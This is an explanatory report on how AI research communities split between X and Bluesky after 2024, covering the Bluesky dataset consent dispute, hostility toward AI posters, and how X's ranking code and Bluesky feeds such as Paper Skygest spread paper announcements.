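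The risk to any one researcher was smaller than these totals suggest. Only 2.5% of accounts subscribed to a blocklist, though many of the rest were probably inactive. The most popular lists were mainly about politics. Four of the 15 with the most subscribers covered AI-generated content, cryptocurrency and Nazi symbols, but a list of people who post AI images would not necessarily include people who study AI. Neither Yan nor 404 Media reported how many people subscribed to the lists of Hugging Face staff.

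Researchers can also lose readers to blocks without having argued with them. In *Who's Blocking Whom?*, Galbiati, Bono and colleagues (2026) studied nearly three million individual blocks from the summer of 2024. Only 5.2% came within a week of a direct interaction between the two accounts, such as a reply, like or follow. The rest would include blocks by people who had quarreled with the account a month earlier and by people who had only read a post they disliked. The best single predictor of a block was how many other people had recently blocked the same account. A high number could reflect bad behavior, but Galbiati and colleagues point out that it could equally reflect fame, controversy or a coordinated campaign.

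### The argument over consent

The objectors' main argument was ethical rather than legal. In *Discussion about dataset removal*, a thread on the dataset's page, tobiasdrundridge accepted that anyone could collect such data but disliked being "treated like a resource." Others thought van Strien should have asked people first and included only those who agreed.

Artists and musicians also objected because they did not want to help improve a technology that might cost them their income. A musician in the thread complained that platforms were saving money by using algorithms instead of human listeners, and that this hurt independent artists. They could reasonably refuse to help even if their own posts made no measurable difference to an AI model.

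Some users had joined Bluesky to keep their posts out of AI training. X's new terms, which allowed training on everything its users posted, had come into force only 11 days before the dataset appeared. Bluesky had said that month that it had "no intention" of training AI on users' posts. Van Strien also announced the dataset as the first from a new Bluesky community organization on Hugging Face, which may have made it look official.

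The objectors also made the practical complaint that people who delete their posts from Bluesky cannot delete them from every downloaded copy. Yan noticed that some critics posted adult material and might have particular reason to worry about permanent copies. In *Ethical issue(s)*, John-breen complained that the later collection of two million posts lacked the easy way to opt out that Bluesky's developer guidelines required. Another commenter replied that the guidelines covered apps and services, not datasets. An earlier research dataset of 235 million Bluesky posts did offer a way to opt out, according to 404 Media, and its creators had anonymized it.

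People who defended the dataset replied that the posts were public and that anyone could make a similar collection from the open firehose in a few hours. Companies could do so without telling anybody, so removing an openly published dataset would hurt independent researchers more than large companies. Such data could help people study moderation, detect spam or build better feeds. Some defenders added that one or two million short posts would contribute almost nothing to training a large language model.

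The defenders were right about access, but this does not settle whether van Strien should have asked, why the collection had to identify authors, or what should happen when someone deletes a post. Many people objected to the lack of consent, and the claim that the data was too small to matter for training does not address that objection. The law is also less favorable to the defenders than some of them assumed. Neil Brown, a lawyer whom 404 Media consulted, said European data protection law does not treat personal data as "fair game" just because someone has made it public. Whether that law applies depends partly on where the people involved are.

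The objectors did not explain how a consent rule could work on an open network. Bluesky's promise about AI training covers only the company, and as *Bluesky, AI, and the battle for consent on the open web* points out, other people can still train models on public posts and profit from them. The same is true on Mastodon, although its posts are harder to collect because it has no central access point. If people who publish their datasets receive death threats, others have more reason to collect data secretly. An opt-in dataset would also probably miss most spammers and harassers, whom moderation researchers particularly need to study.

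Most of the critics had ordinary profiles. Yan found that accounts explicitly opposed to AI training, together with those that posted adult material, made up only 10% to 20% of them. Some people working in AI also shared the critics' concerns, so the dispute was not simply between artists and AI researchers. Margaret Mitchell, Hugging Face's chief ethics scientist, welcomed the attention to AI ethics and called for real informed consent. Van Strien agreed in the thread that letting people choose could have been a better approach.

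### Bluesky's own AI product

Bluesky faced similar opposition in March 2026 when it announced Attie, an AI app that builds custom feeds from users' descriptions of the posts they want to see. Attie runs on Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, according to Gizmodo's *Bluesky Has a New App, and It's All About AI* (2026). The app was optional and separate from the main Bluesky app.

*Bluesky Users Respond With Overwhelming Disgust to Platform's New AI* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes one reply as "Cool! How do we block it?" Within a day, the account of Attie, the new AI, was the second most blocked on Bluesky, after US Vice President JD Vance's, according to MediaCat's *Bluesky trials agentic social app*. By March 31, 142,695 users had blocked Attie's account and 2,259 had followed it.

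The reaction to Attie was large, but it doesn't show that most Bluesky users oppose AI. The number of blocks equals about 5% of the 2.74 million accounts that bskycheck recorded as active in one week. Other users may have disliked Attie without blocking it. Its small number of followers is also weak evidence of opposition, because most people could not yet use the app.

Some of the anger may have been about Attie coming from Bluesky itself, because people can ignore an outside service more easily than a product from the company that runs their social network. Mike Masnick, who edits Techdirt and sits on Bluesky's board, defended Attie but called the negative reaction understandable. He had already made AI-powered feeds with two independent services, Graze and Surf, and recalled little controversy about them.

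In interviews, users also expressed more varied opinions than the number of blocks suggests. For *Okay, I've Actually Softened My Take on This*, Mahinpei, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people, 16 of them Bluesky users, in the months after the announcement. Participants discussed seven possible uses of generative AI on social media, such as writing a post, correcting its grammar or choosing what appears in a feed. Their answers depended on who controlled the system, whether people could turn it off and whether it replaced human conversation. One participant liked the idea of AI helping users adjust their own feeds but was warier if a company controlled the settings for profit. Another, who considered AI's costs to society "pretty indisputable," said that consent and payment for training data could change some of their opinions.

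The 20 participants had volunteered for an interview about AI, and 12 had technical experience with these platforms, so their views may be milder than usual. Mahinpei and colleagues asked about AI features, and someone could reject all of those features and still be happy to read a researcher's post about how language models work.

### Talking about AI on Bluesky

Many people who speak favorably of AI on Bluesky get hostile replies. In September 2025 the blogger Manton Reece wrote that AI researchers were all still on X and would not move somewhere they "would just be criticized." He exaggerated by saying "all," but others had the same impression.

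In August 2026 Masnick said on Bluesky that several acquaintances had left for X because they used AI agents in their work and were ridiculed whenever they mentioned it. He said more than one person had made such comments that month. Some said, in effect, "I'd spend more time on Bluesky if people weren't so anti-AI." Others disliked X but felt that "all the useful AI talk is on X." Gruber (2026), who writes Daring Fireball, quotes the thread at length.

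Masnick's account is somewhat credible because a Bluesky board member has good reason to play down the problem. But it describes only Masnick's acquaintances, whom Masnick called users of AI tools, not researchers. Masnick had also had friendly conversations about AI on Bluesky and was partly complaining about the platform's reputation.

Gruber thought the reputation was accurate. Gruber had recently argued against watermarking AI-generated text, which means hiding a detectable pattern in its word choice. Readers elsewhere debated whether watermarks would make the writing worse. On Bluesky, many replied that AI text was already gibberish and that Gruber must be using AI to write and be afraid of getting caught. Replies that don't address the argument might particularly discourage people who write technical papers.

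Yet Bluesky does have an active AI community, including engineers, professors, economists and people who work on policy. One regular member guesses that it has thousands of members. This person agrees that the typical Bluesky user is hostile to AI, but still enjoys posting there. They advise newcomers not to begin with remarks like "I'm going to get hate for this," which tend to invite hostility. They also suggest spending at least as much time on curious readers as on critics, and supporting other people who post about AI.

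Some members also recommend blocking. The worst harassment often begins when a large account opposed to AI quotes a smaller one and its followers join in, and blocking the large account can stop this. AI researchers therefore make Bluesky tolerable for themselves with the same tool that cuts them off from readers. By blocking, they lose touch with more people who object to AI's present harms or think its abilities are oversold, some of whom alignment researchers may want to reach.

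### How much hostility explains

The dataset dispute cannot explain why computer scientists were slow to join Bluesky. They were already well behind scholars in the arts and humanities in Quelle and colleagues' list of Bluesky accounts, which probably dates from mid-November 2024, before the dispute began. Academics who had posted about AI were nevertheless more likely to join than comparable academics who had not, so any reputation Bluesky already had for hostility to AI did not keep many of them from opening accounts.

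Laboratory staff may have behaved differently from academics. One person Yan quoted remembered Hugging Face employees and researchers as "the only people who really moved there." This is one person's impression, but it suggests that most of the industry had stayed on X before the dispute gave anyone a new reason to stay.

Hostility to AI could still have driven away researchers who had already joined, but Bluesky was losing users of every kind. Similarweb estimates that the app's user numbers fell by 52% between the end of 2024 and mid-2026. If the number of machine learning researchers fell by more than that, hostility would be a plausible explanation for the extra loss. Nobody appears to have counted them, so the size of any extra loss is unknown.

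Sokoto and colleagues compared users before and after they appeared on a blocklist and found no drop in their activity or popularity, and in some cases an increase. But people on blocklists tend to be unusually active, popular and political. A researcher who uses social media mainly to share papers, and who already has an audience on X, might give up on Bluesky more easily.

The comments that Masnick reported suggest two reasons for preferring X. One is the hostility of Bluesky's users, and people put off by it might return if those users became friendlier. The other is the useful discussion on X. People who dislike X but go there for that discussion would probably stay even if Bluesky were friendlier, because the people they want to read are still on X.

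The two reasons also reinforce each other. A newcomer with few colleagues on Bluesky gets few friendly replies, so the hostile ones stand out more. Colleagues who hear about the hostile replies then have less reason to join.

Hostility may also have kept people from joining. In the earlier example of 80 laboratory researchers, if Bluesky's reputation for hostility cut each colleague's chance of following a move from 2% to 1%, the moves would stop spreading, even if nobody in the group received a hostile reply. Counts of blocks or departures would not include researchers who stayed away.

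## Where each AI research community posts now

Staff at the large AI laboratories hold much of their public discussion on X. University researchers are split between X and Bluesky, and many AI ethics researchers have accounts on Bluesky. Writers from the rationalist forums, websites where people discuss reasoning and the dangers of AI, post long essays on their own sites and shorter remarks on X.

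Nobody seems to have counted each community's posts, so the table relies on news reports, studies of groups of accounts, and people's own profiles.

| Community | Where it mainly posts in 2026 | Evidence | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff of large Western AI laboratories | X, though many also have Bluesky accounts | News reporting and many public examples, but no count of staff | Moderate |
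| Staff of Chinese laboratories | X for readers abroad, Chinese platforms such as WeChat at home | One news report and one widely read post | Weak |
| University machine learning groups | Divided between X and Bluesky | Studies of accounts and of who follows whom | Moderate for having accounts, weak for where they post most |
| Language-processing researchers | Probably both X and Bluesky | Starter packs and individual profiles | Weak |
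| AI ethics researchers | Probably Bluesky and services connected to it | Individual profiles, some of them recently updated | Weak |
| AI safety organizations | Both X and Bluesky | Official accounts, dated posts and an analysis of accounts on X | Moderate for using both, weak for which comes first |
| Writers from the rationalist forums | Forums and newsletters for essays, X for short posts | One writer's explicit statement and readers' complaints | Moderate |

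### What a Bluesky profile can establish

Many of the named cases below come from accounts listed between July and September 2026 by Flashes, an app that displays accounts from Bluesky's network. Its lists mix AI researchers with comedians, politicians and a chess grandmaster, so they don't show what share of any community is on Bluesky. They also don't include post dates.

The job listed in a profile can hint at whether a researcher still uses the account. Geoffrey Irving (2025), an alignment researcher, described himself on Bluesky as chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. By September 2026 the profile named a new employer, Resolution, so Irving was presumably still updating it. Yarin Gal, who teaches machine learning at Oxford, still listed a job at the "AI Safety Institute," a name the government dropped in February 2025. Neither detail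 shows whether they still post, since people can update a job title without posting or post every day under an old one.

Bluesky lets people use a web domain they control as their username, which can help show who owns an account. Anthropic and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, both use their own domains, so their accounts are almost certainly genuine. A username on Bluesky's domain is weaker evidence, because anyone could have registered it first.

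Starter packs also go out of date. Jaiswal (2024), in *Trying Bluesky*, collected the most common packs for machine learning and language processing on November 24, 2024, and warned that their creators might change or delete them. Researchers in those packs may also have stopped using Bluesky within weeks.

### Staff of the large laboratories

The clearest account of where laboratory staff talk is *Elon Musk's X is the AI community group chat*, a September report for Axios by Fischer and Mills (2026). It describes new models, research papers, job moves and technical arguments circulating on X as they happen, often before other media cover them. Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI and Tesla, coined the term "vibe coding" in a post there in 2025, and an Anthropic researcher's resignation thread drew over 100 million views in September 2026.

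Company leaders have also been joining or returning to X. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, opened an account in July 2026 with a post supporting open AI models. Mark Zuckerberg began posting on X again in 2026 after barely using an account created in 2009, even though Zuckerberg's company, Meta, owns Threads.

Fischer and Mills point out that the AI research community on Twitter predates Musk's ownership. It was already influential when he completed the purchase, only about a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. When AI companies began racing one another, many of the people involved already followed each other there. To leave, each of them would have had to rebuild those connections elsewhere, at a time when missing a day's news mattered more than before.

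According to Engadget's *Digg is back again, this time to aggregate AI news*, the news site Digg relaunched in 2026 with a list that uses X's follow graph to rank the influence of 1,000 people in AI research, investing and media. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, came first.

*AI discourse analyzed*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a similar exercise. It began with about 50 hand-picked Twitter accounts and added others according to who followed whom. An AI model read up to 1,000 posts from each account to check that its owner really did write about AI. The final collection held 400,000 posts from about 740 people, whom the model sorted into five camps:

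- people who think institutions and technical safeguards can make advanced AI safe
- people who expect superintelligence to kill everyone by default and want a moratorium
- people who want to reach human-level AI quickly by using more computing power and data
- people who want AI models to be openly available
- people who doubt that language models will lead to human-level AI and care more about present harms

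An alignment researcher on X can therefore find critics as well as allies. But the post describes the work as exploratory, and a different choice of first 50 accounts might have produced different camps. Both this list and Digg's start from X's data, so neither could include an influential researcher who had left. They are good evidence that X has a large and varied AI community, but they don't measure how many researchers are missing from it.

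Many AI lab staff have Bluesky accounts. Flashes lists Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI; Chris Olah of Anthropic; Murray Shanahan of Google DeepMind; Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist; and Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French company Mistral. There is also an account in Karpathy's name, although he introduced the term "vibe coding" on X. These accounts fit simple contagion, but the profiles do not show how many of the owners have used them lately.

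### Chinese laboratories

Researchers at Chinese laboratories use X to reach readers abroad, according to a Wired report that Fischer and Mills cite. Fischer and Mills think this partly explains the popularity of open models, which anyone can download and run. The Chinese government blocks X in mainland China, so posting on X is a poor way to reach colleagues at home.

Some researchers post on Chinese platforms. In *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, Zhang (2026) translates parts of a post that Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, published on WeChat, a messaging and publishing app. Liu writes kernels, the small programs that make AI models run efficiently on chips, and expected AI to write them equally well within six months to a year. Liu argued that slowing down would achieve nothing because other companies would build the same systems anyway, and did not trust Anthropic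 or OpenAI to make the most advanced AI cheap and open to everyone. Liu cut one passage short for fear of the censors.

The post, which went viral in September 2026, was about competition between laboratories and life alongside superhuman AI, subjects many safety researchers write about. Someone who followed only English-language accounts on X would have needed a translator to learn of it. One post and one news report aren't enough to establish how Chinese researchers divide their time, and those who write in English on X may be unusual among their colleagues.

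### University and language-processing researchers

University researchers in AI who joined Bluesky can find a sizable community there.

Huynh, Tian and Rodríguez (2026), in *Group Dynamics of Engagement with AI Topics on Bluesky*, used starter packs to find AI accounts on the platform. They searched for posts that mentioned a starter pack along with terms such as "machine learning" or "LLM" (large language model). They sorted the AI packs by hand, downloaded the member lists and recorded who followed whom. Packs on the technical and professional practice of AI contained 1,826 accounts. A separate search for computer science found 2,822 accounts.

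The AI research group was well connected, with an average of 103 follow links per account, compared with 77 in a physics group of almost the same size and 61 in the larger computer science group. Its most-followed account had 753 followers within the group, about 41% of the members. Economists averaged 211 links per account, but their group was also much bigger.

Because of these links, an AI researcher who opens Bluesky will probably see posts from colleagues, if those colleagues still post there. The community may be less close than the links suggest, because starter packs encourage their members to follow one another. A person's links also remain if they stop using Bluesky without deleting their account.

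Huynh and colleagues also collected the members' posts from January 2025 to August 2026. Mentions of Claude rose in early 2026 and stayed higher, so members were still writing about AI more than a year after the rush to join. That trend is for all 17 groups combined, including doctors, economists and plant scientists, so AI researchers may have contributed little to it.

The same study found 2,398 accounts in packs for artists who reject AI, more than in the AI research packs. Another 588 were in packs for activists opposed to AI, and only 3.9% of those also appeared in an AI research pack. These counts depend on which packs the search found, so they don't measure how common each opinion is on Bluesky. The small overlap suggests that the activists and the AI researchers have gathered around different packs.

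Researchers who study how computers process human language had their own starter packs by November 2024, and Jaiswal's note lists several. Flashes lists Greg Durrett, a professor at New York University, and Anna Rogers of the IT University of Copenhagen, who helps run ACL Rolling Review, the peer review system shared by many of the field's conferences. So some well-placed researchers in the field have at least set up accounts. No available figure separates language processing from the rest of computer science, so there is no good basis for saying that it moved more than other areas of AI.

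Academics from other parts of AI are on Flashes as well. Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI and cognition at the Santa Fe Institute, has an account that links to a newsletter. Kosta Derpanis, a computer vision researcher at York University in Toronto, joined in November 2024, the month of the US election. Derpanis is publicity chair for ECCV 2026, a leading computer vision conference, and so has a reason to keep accounts wherever its authors might be.

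### AI ethics researchers

AI ethics researchers study harms such as discrimination, surveillance and the mistreatment of workers. Many come from the social sciences, law or the humanities. Academics in the social sciences and humanities joined Bluesky at higher rates than computer scientists did, and ethics researchers probably did too, though nobody seems to have counted them.

Several of the best-known researchers have Bluesky accounts. Flashes lists Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face, Sandra Wachter of the University of Oxford and Rumman Chowdhury, who runs Humane Intelligence. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal and chief advisor to the AI Now Institute, also has an account.

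Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, and Abeba Birhane of Trinity College Dublin use addresses on Blacksky, a separate service created by and for Black users that runs on the same open network as Bluesky. Bluesky users can follow both researchers without opening another account, so they lose few readers by using Blacksky. In September 2026 Gebru's profile advertised preorders for a book, *Deep Unlearning*, which suggests the profile had been updated recently.

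Like most academics who joined Bluesky, these researchers may have kept their X accounts, and their profiles do not show which platform they use more.

### AI safety organizations

METR's president, Chris Painter, maintains a starter pack called "AI Bluesky," which Painter's profile describes as "artisanal hand-crafted." According to METR's *Chris Painter*, Painter mainly deals with governments and AI laboratories. The pack could help newcomers from governments or laboratories find AI researchers. It is weaker evidence of Painter's own activity, since a starter pack keeps working after its creator stops posting. METR also has an account, according to Flashes.

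Other people who work on AI risk have accounts, but it is equally hard to judge how they use them. One is Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher formerly at DeepMind and OpenAI. Flashes lists Yoshua Bengio, the Montreal computer scientist who founded the safety organization LawZero, and Toby Ord, the Oxford philosopher who wrote *The Precipice*, a book about threats to humanity's survival.

Between July and November 2025, Irving used Bluesky to announce research, advertise jobs and raise money. One post introduced ControlArena, a free software library for studying how to detect and block malicious actions by AI systems. Others promoted the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £15 million for alignment research. In late November, Irving reported over 800 applications from 42 countries and asked for help covering a shortfall of £13 million to £17 million, because about 100 of the applications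 were very promising.

Irving also discussed technical questions there. In October 2025 Ord argued that reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, can teach a model at most one bit of information (the answer to a single yes-or-no question) per attempt if the only feedback is success or failure. Irving agreed that such training is less efficient than learning from text, but wrote a thread explaining why one bit is not a limit in practice.

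The Alignment Project used Bluesky to seek applicants from outside the field. Irving shared a post there by one of the project's advisors, encouraging cognitive scientists and neuroscientists to apply. Neuroscientists had moved to Bluesky in large numbers the year before, and those who had stopped reading X would have missed an announcement made only on X.

Irving's last known post is from November 28, 2025. The only sign of activity in 2026 is an updated job title, so Irving may be posting less.

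X also has many safety researchers. Two of the five camps in *AI discourse analyzed* think advanced AI could be catastrophic, and they differ mainly over whether anyone can build it safely. A safety organization that posted only on Bluesky would lose touch with many of its colleagues.

### Threads, Mastodon and LinkedIn

A platform's total size is a poor guide to where specialists talk. Fischer and Mills cite Similarweb estimates that Threads had 141.5 million daily mobile users in January 2026, compared with 125 million for X. They still place the AI community on X, and they describe people interested in AI as a tiny part of X's users.

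Mastodon still has some users in computing, particularly in information security. Steven Murdoch, who leads a security research group at University College London, lists Mastodon and X addresses in a Bluesky profile. This is a simple example of multi-homing, although the profile doesn't show whether Murdoch posts the same things on all three platforms. No group of AI researchers comparable to the security community on infosec.exchange is known to have settled on Mastodon.

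LinkedIn profiles serve as résumés, so the site suits job advertisements and announcements aimed at people in business. People who avoid both X and Bluesky for political reasons may still read it. Nobody appears to have measured how much AI research circulates there, which may be why most accounts of the split leave it out.

### Forums, newsletters and writing that appears only on X

Much alignment writing first appears outside these social networks. LessWrong is the main rationalist forum, and the Alignment Forum is its more technical sister site, where only approved members can post directly. Researchers use both for essays, early results and explanations of their papers. Anyone can read them without an account, and comments stay attached to the work they discuss.

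Shorter, quicker discussion often takes place on X. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes long weekly surveys of AI news, describes his Bluesky account as "a pure backup" in its profile and directs readers to Twitter, according to Flashes.

Some readers who refuse to use X complain that they can no longer follow writers they value. Their main example is Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who posts far more on X than on LessWrong. These readers can sometimes use mirror sites, which copy public posts from X, but the mirrors don't work for accounts restricted to approved followers.

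One proposed remedy for the split is to copy posts between sites automatically. The technology writer Molly White publishes short posts on a personal website and sends them to X, Bluesky and Mastodon at the same time. LessWrong could in principle import posts from writers who agreed.

Regular users of both sites have objected that such copies would fit badly. People on X joke, argue with strangers and write for onlookers, whereas LessWrong readers expect more careful writing. A thread moved from one site to the other often needs complete rewriting. Some of Yudkowsky's longer pieces are republished on LessWrong as full posts, so readers who avoid X probably miss more of the replies and corrections than of the major arguments.

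Newsletters offer another way around the problem because they arrive by email, so readers do not need an account on X or Bluesky. In *Import AI 421*, Jack Clark, who works at Anthropic, told readers about a paper by MIRI researchers on the technical tools needed to slow or stop AI progress. Subscribers therefore learned of a paper by some of the strongest critics of AI development from an employee of one of the companies developing it. They still depended on Clark to select the paper.

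## How a research paper travels on X and on Bluesky

A researcher with 2,000 followers each on X and Bluesky might announce a paper on detecting deception in language models with the same two sentences, chart and arXiv link on both platforms. X's ranking program determines which followers see the post in the default feed, and it may also show it to strangers. On Bluesky, followers who use the Following feed will see it if they open the app soon enough. Strangers will see it only if someone reposts it, Bluesky's Discover feed selects it or a custom feed includes it.

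### How X chooses who sees a post

X published the code for its default feed, For You, on January 20, 2026, according to the marketing news site PPC Land (2026), and has updated it several times since. In notes to the May release, X (2026) described how the system works. Antipov (2026) reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* that the August release added the weights for likes, replies and other actions. By then, X was also testing a tool to tell people whether it had quietly limited the reach of their posts, according to Bell's *X is testing a tool…* (2026).

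The most recent weights come from *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread from around the start of December 2026 by Mick, an X user who reads each release with Claude's help. The figures are one person's interpretation of the code, and the public version is missing at least one relevant setting.

When someone opens For You, X gathers recent posts from accounts the person follows and posts from strangers that resemble what the person has liked, replied to or shared. To find the strangers' posts, X represents the person and each post as lists of numbers, multiplies the corresponding numbers and adds up the results. A higher total means a closer match.

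The program then removes posts the person has already seen, posts from accounts they have muted or blocked, and posts containing words they have muted. Someone who has muted the word "deception" will not see the researcher's announcement if it contains that word.

Next, a model based on xAI's Grok estimates how likely the person is to take each of a list of actions, such as liking the post, replying to it or reporting it. The post's score is the sum of these probabilities, each multiplied by a weight:

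score = Σ (weight × probability of the action)

The program lowers the scores of authors who would otherwise appear repeatedly, adjusts the scores of strangers' posts and shows the highest-scoring posts.

The table applies some of Mick's weights to two people, a colleague and a stranger, using invented probabilities. The colleague and the researcher follow each other and often talk, while the stranger mostly reads about programming.

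| Action | Weight | Colleague's probability | Points | Stranger's probability | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes the post | 0.708 | 10% | 0.07 | 2% | 0.01 |
| Replies, when the two follow each other | 20 | 2% | 0.40 | 0% | 0 |
| Copies the link to the post | 20 | 1% | 0.20 | 0.1% | 0.02 |
| Marks it "not interested" | −55.72 | 0.5% | −0.28 | 3% | −1.67 |
| Total | | | 0.39 | | −1.64 |

Likes add very little to either total. The stranger's score is low mainly because of a predicted 3% chance that they will mark the post "not interested," and one such predicted response cancels out nearly 79 predicted likes. The program subtracts these points even if nobody has complained about the post.

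These weights make it hard for a specialized paper to reach people who don't already read about its subject, though they may still let it reach some opponents. The actions that X listed in May include replying, but the list doesn't distinguish friendly replies from hostile ones. A skeptic who regularly argues with alignment researchers might therefore see the announcement, while one who ignores them probably would not.

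X changes the weights often. According to Antipov, copying a link to a post counted for 40 times as much as a like in August, but in Mick's later figures it counted for about 28 times as much. The penalty for "not interested" grew from 43.2 points to 55.72 over the same period. Advice on how to get a paper noticed can therefore go out of date within months. NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics quoted an older figure from an analyst's reading of the 2023 code, in which a reply was worth 27 retweets.

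### How far the announcement can spread on X

A researcher with 2,000 followers has a way to reach strangers on X. According to Mick, X tests new posts from accounts with fewer than 50,000 followers by showing them to people who don't follow the account, at about the sixteenth position in their feeds. The test covers a post's first two hours or first 200 views, and early likes help determine which posts X tests. X shows these posts only to people who read the language they are written in.

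Colleagues who see a paper's announcement early can help it reach more people, so the researcher might do better to post when those colleagues are awake than at a convenient local time.

When X's For You feed shows users posts from accounts they don't follow, it includes only original posts. A well-known professor's repost of the announcement can therefore reach the professor's followers but not other users, while a new post by the professor about the paper can reach both. This rule favors accounts such as AK's, which write their own posts about other people's papers.

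Ranking also affects which replies readers see under the announcement. Moon (2026) reports in *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow* that X began giving more prominence to replies from accounts a reader follows in July. Readers who follow several machine learning researchers are now more likely to see those researchers' objections near the top, but a good objection from a student they don't follow may be harder to find.

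The For You feed drops posts once they are 48 hours old. A paper can return to the feed if someone writes a new post about it, but the original announcement cannot build an audience there over several weeks.

Asking people to share a paper may also backfire on X. X labels posts that push people to reply, share or click, which could include a request such as "please share this with your lab". Its code describes removing the points that a labeled post would have earned from those actions. Mick thinks this rule is already active but could not confirm it, because the public code does not include the final switch.

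Another rule in the code would be worse for research papers, but X has not turned it on. It would cut the score of a stranger's post by 70% if the post received far more link clicks than usual or more than seven reposts for every 100 likes. A useful paper announcement could easily meet either condition, since it is meant to get people to open the paper and share it.

People can avoid most of this ranking by switching to a chronological feed, but the default algorithmic feed may still influence them afterwards. In an experiment published in Nature in 2026, people assigned to X's algorithmic feed became more likely to follow conservative political activists, and the effects lasted after they stopped using it (Nature Asia, 2026). The feed also gave less prominence to traditional news outlets. The experiment was about politics, not research, but it shows that a ranking program can change whom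 people follow, and therefore what they later see in a chronological feed.

### Links and paid accounts on X

Paper announcements nearly always include a link, and many people believe that X penalizes posts with links. Musk encouraged this belief in 2023 when he wrote that X's algorithm was designed to maximize time spent on the site, so links got less attention because they led people away. Axios' *Musk says X discourages links in posts* (2023) reports that he advised people to publish long posts on X instead.

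Many people responded by putting the link in the first reply instead of the main post. In July 2026, after Mark Zuckerberg shared an article about AI, X's head of product, Nikita Bier, told him that this was no longer necessary. When the investor Paul Graham asked whether X had stopped penalizing links, Musk answered, "We haven't for over a year."

Bier had previously denied any such penalty. Roboin's *Is “posts with links are penalized” on X a myth?* (2025) reports Bier's explanation that people open a link and forget to return to like the post or reply to it, so the program gets little sign that the post was good. X began testing a design that kept the post partly visible while people read the linked page. In April 2026, Bier called the supposed penalty "Fake news," according to Roboin's *X says link deboosting is a myth* (2026).

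The published code supports the claim that there is no explicit penalty for links. PPC Land found no rule aimed at links in the January release, and X's description of the May release doesn't mention one. But PPC Land found that the January model did not predict whether people would click through to another website. If someone spends an hour reading the deception paper and never returns to the post, that hour does not count in the post's favor. Links could therefore reduce a post's reach without any rule against them.

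Steven Adler, an AI safety researcher, made the same distinction in response to Musk. Adler recalled people saying that X had never penalized links directly but that there were "various indirect negative pressures on them," which might still exist.

Measurements from 2025 and 2026 show that posts with links do badly, though they don't establish why. Laura Hazard Owen of Nieman Lab collected the 200 latest posts from each of 18 large accounts, mostly news publishers, and added up the likes, comments and reposts, according to Daring Fireball's *Nieman Journalism Lab* (2026). Links seemed to reduce the publishers' engagement. But Bier's explanation would predict low engagement even if just as many people had seen the posts, and the study didn't compare views, so it can't establish whether fewer people saw them.

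A larger study by Buffer, which sells tools for managing social media accounts, covered 18.8 million posts from 71,000 accounts. MediaCat's *Why Catturd beats the New York Times on X* reports that links from regular accounts got almost no engagement on average, compared with about 0.4% for text posts and 0.2% for images. PPC Land gives a figure of 94% fewer views for posts with links, but does not explain how it arrived at this number.

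Wording seems to matter as well. According to Social Media Today, Musk said in October 2025 that a link with almost no description would get weak distribution, while one with an interesting description or image would do better. The researcher's announcement has two sentences and a chart, so it is closer to the second kind. A post with only the paper's title and link would be a poor choice.

Paying for X Premium probably helps, but it is unclear how much. Subscribers get priority placement in replies, and Buffer found that their posts reached about ten times as many people on average as other users' posts, according to Social Media Today. A researcher who subscribes may gain less than that, because people who pay are likely to post more often, take more care over their posts and already have larger audiences. X mentions no boost for subscribers in its description of the May code, but the description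 does not list every rule or weight.

Subscribers can also write posts of up to 25,000 characters, compared with the usual 280, according to X. That is enough to explain a paper's method, main results and limitations without sending readers to another site. In *Do Posts with Links Affect Content Performance on X?*, Buffer advises delivering the main message on X and treating the link as supplementary. The drawback is that people may discuss the summary without opening the paper.

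X raised the price of posting a link automatically through its API from $0.01 to $0.20, according to The Verge (2026). Posting links to 200 new arXiv papers a day this way would now cost $40 a day, or $14,600 a year, up from $730 a year. People who post by hand in the app do not pay this charge.

### How the announcement spreads on Bluesky

Bluesky's Following feed puts the newest posts first, so the researcher's announcement starts at the top and moves down as other people post. Including a link or getting few likes doesn't affect its position.

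Followers miss a paper's announcement mainly because newer posts push it down their feeds. If a feed receives 900 posts a day, a follower who opens the app eight hours after the announcement will find about 300 posts above it. Someone who follows only a few accounts that rarely post could still find it near the top the next day.

Reposts bring the announcement to other people's followers and give it another chance to appear near the top of the feed. People who have blocked the researcher through a blocklist won't see it, even if their friends repost it.

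Custom feeds can show the announcement to more people. Some show everyone the same selection of posts about machine learning. Others show each person a different selection, and these are harder to build because the program needs a list of the accounts that person follows.

### Paper Skygest

The best evidence on how people read papers on Bluesky comes from one of these personalized feeds, which shows people posts about research from accounts they already follow. Greenwood and Garg built the feed at Cornell Tech, opened it to the public in March 2025, and describe it in *Paper Skygest* (2026).

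Skygest monitors Bluesky's public stream and saves posts that link to a journal or preprint site. It also saves posts containing at least three keywords typical of paper announcements, even without a link. For each user, it finds up to ten recent paper posts from every account that person follows, sorts them by time and keeps the newest 150. It updates these lists every 20 minutes and when the user opens the feed.

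The deception paper would qualify for Skygest because of its arXiv link. A follower who opens Skygest the next morning might find it in fifth place, even if hundreds of posts about politics and other subjects had pushed it down the Following feed. One user wrote that Skygest made Bluesky useful again for following research after their main feed had "descended into full politics."

Skygest mostly helps people keep up with researchers they already know about. In the standard version, someone who doesn't follow a paper's author won't see the author's post announcing it, even if a friend reposts it. In November 2025, Greenwood and Garg began showing reposts and quotes to randomly chosen users. People who follow too few researchers to fill the feed also see a general selection of papers from other users' feeds.

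Between its launch and mid-September 2025, an average of 1,029 people used the Skygest feed each day, about 0.1% of Bluesky's daily users. Some of them may not have looked at it, because the Bluesky app sometimes loads feeds in advance. About half of the users who got past the introductory notices effectively stopped using Skygest after a week. The rest kept coming back, and about 810 people used it at least five days a week.

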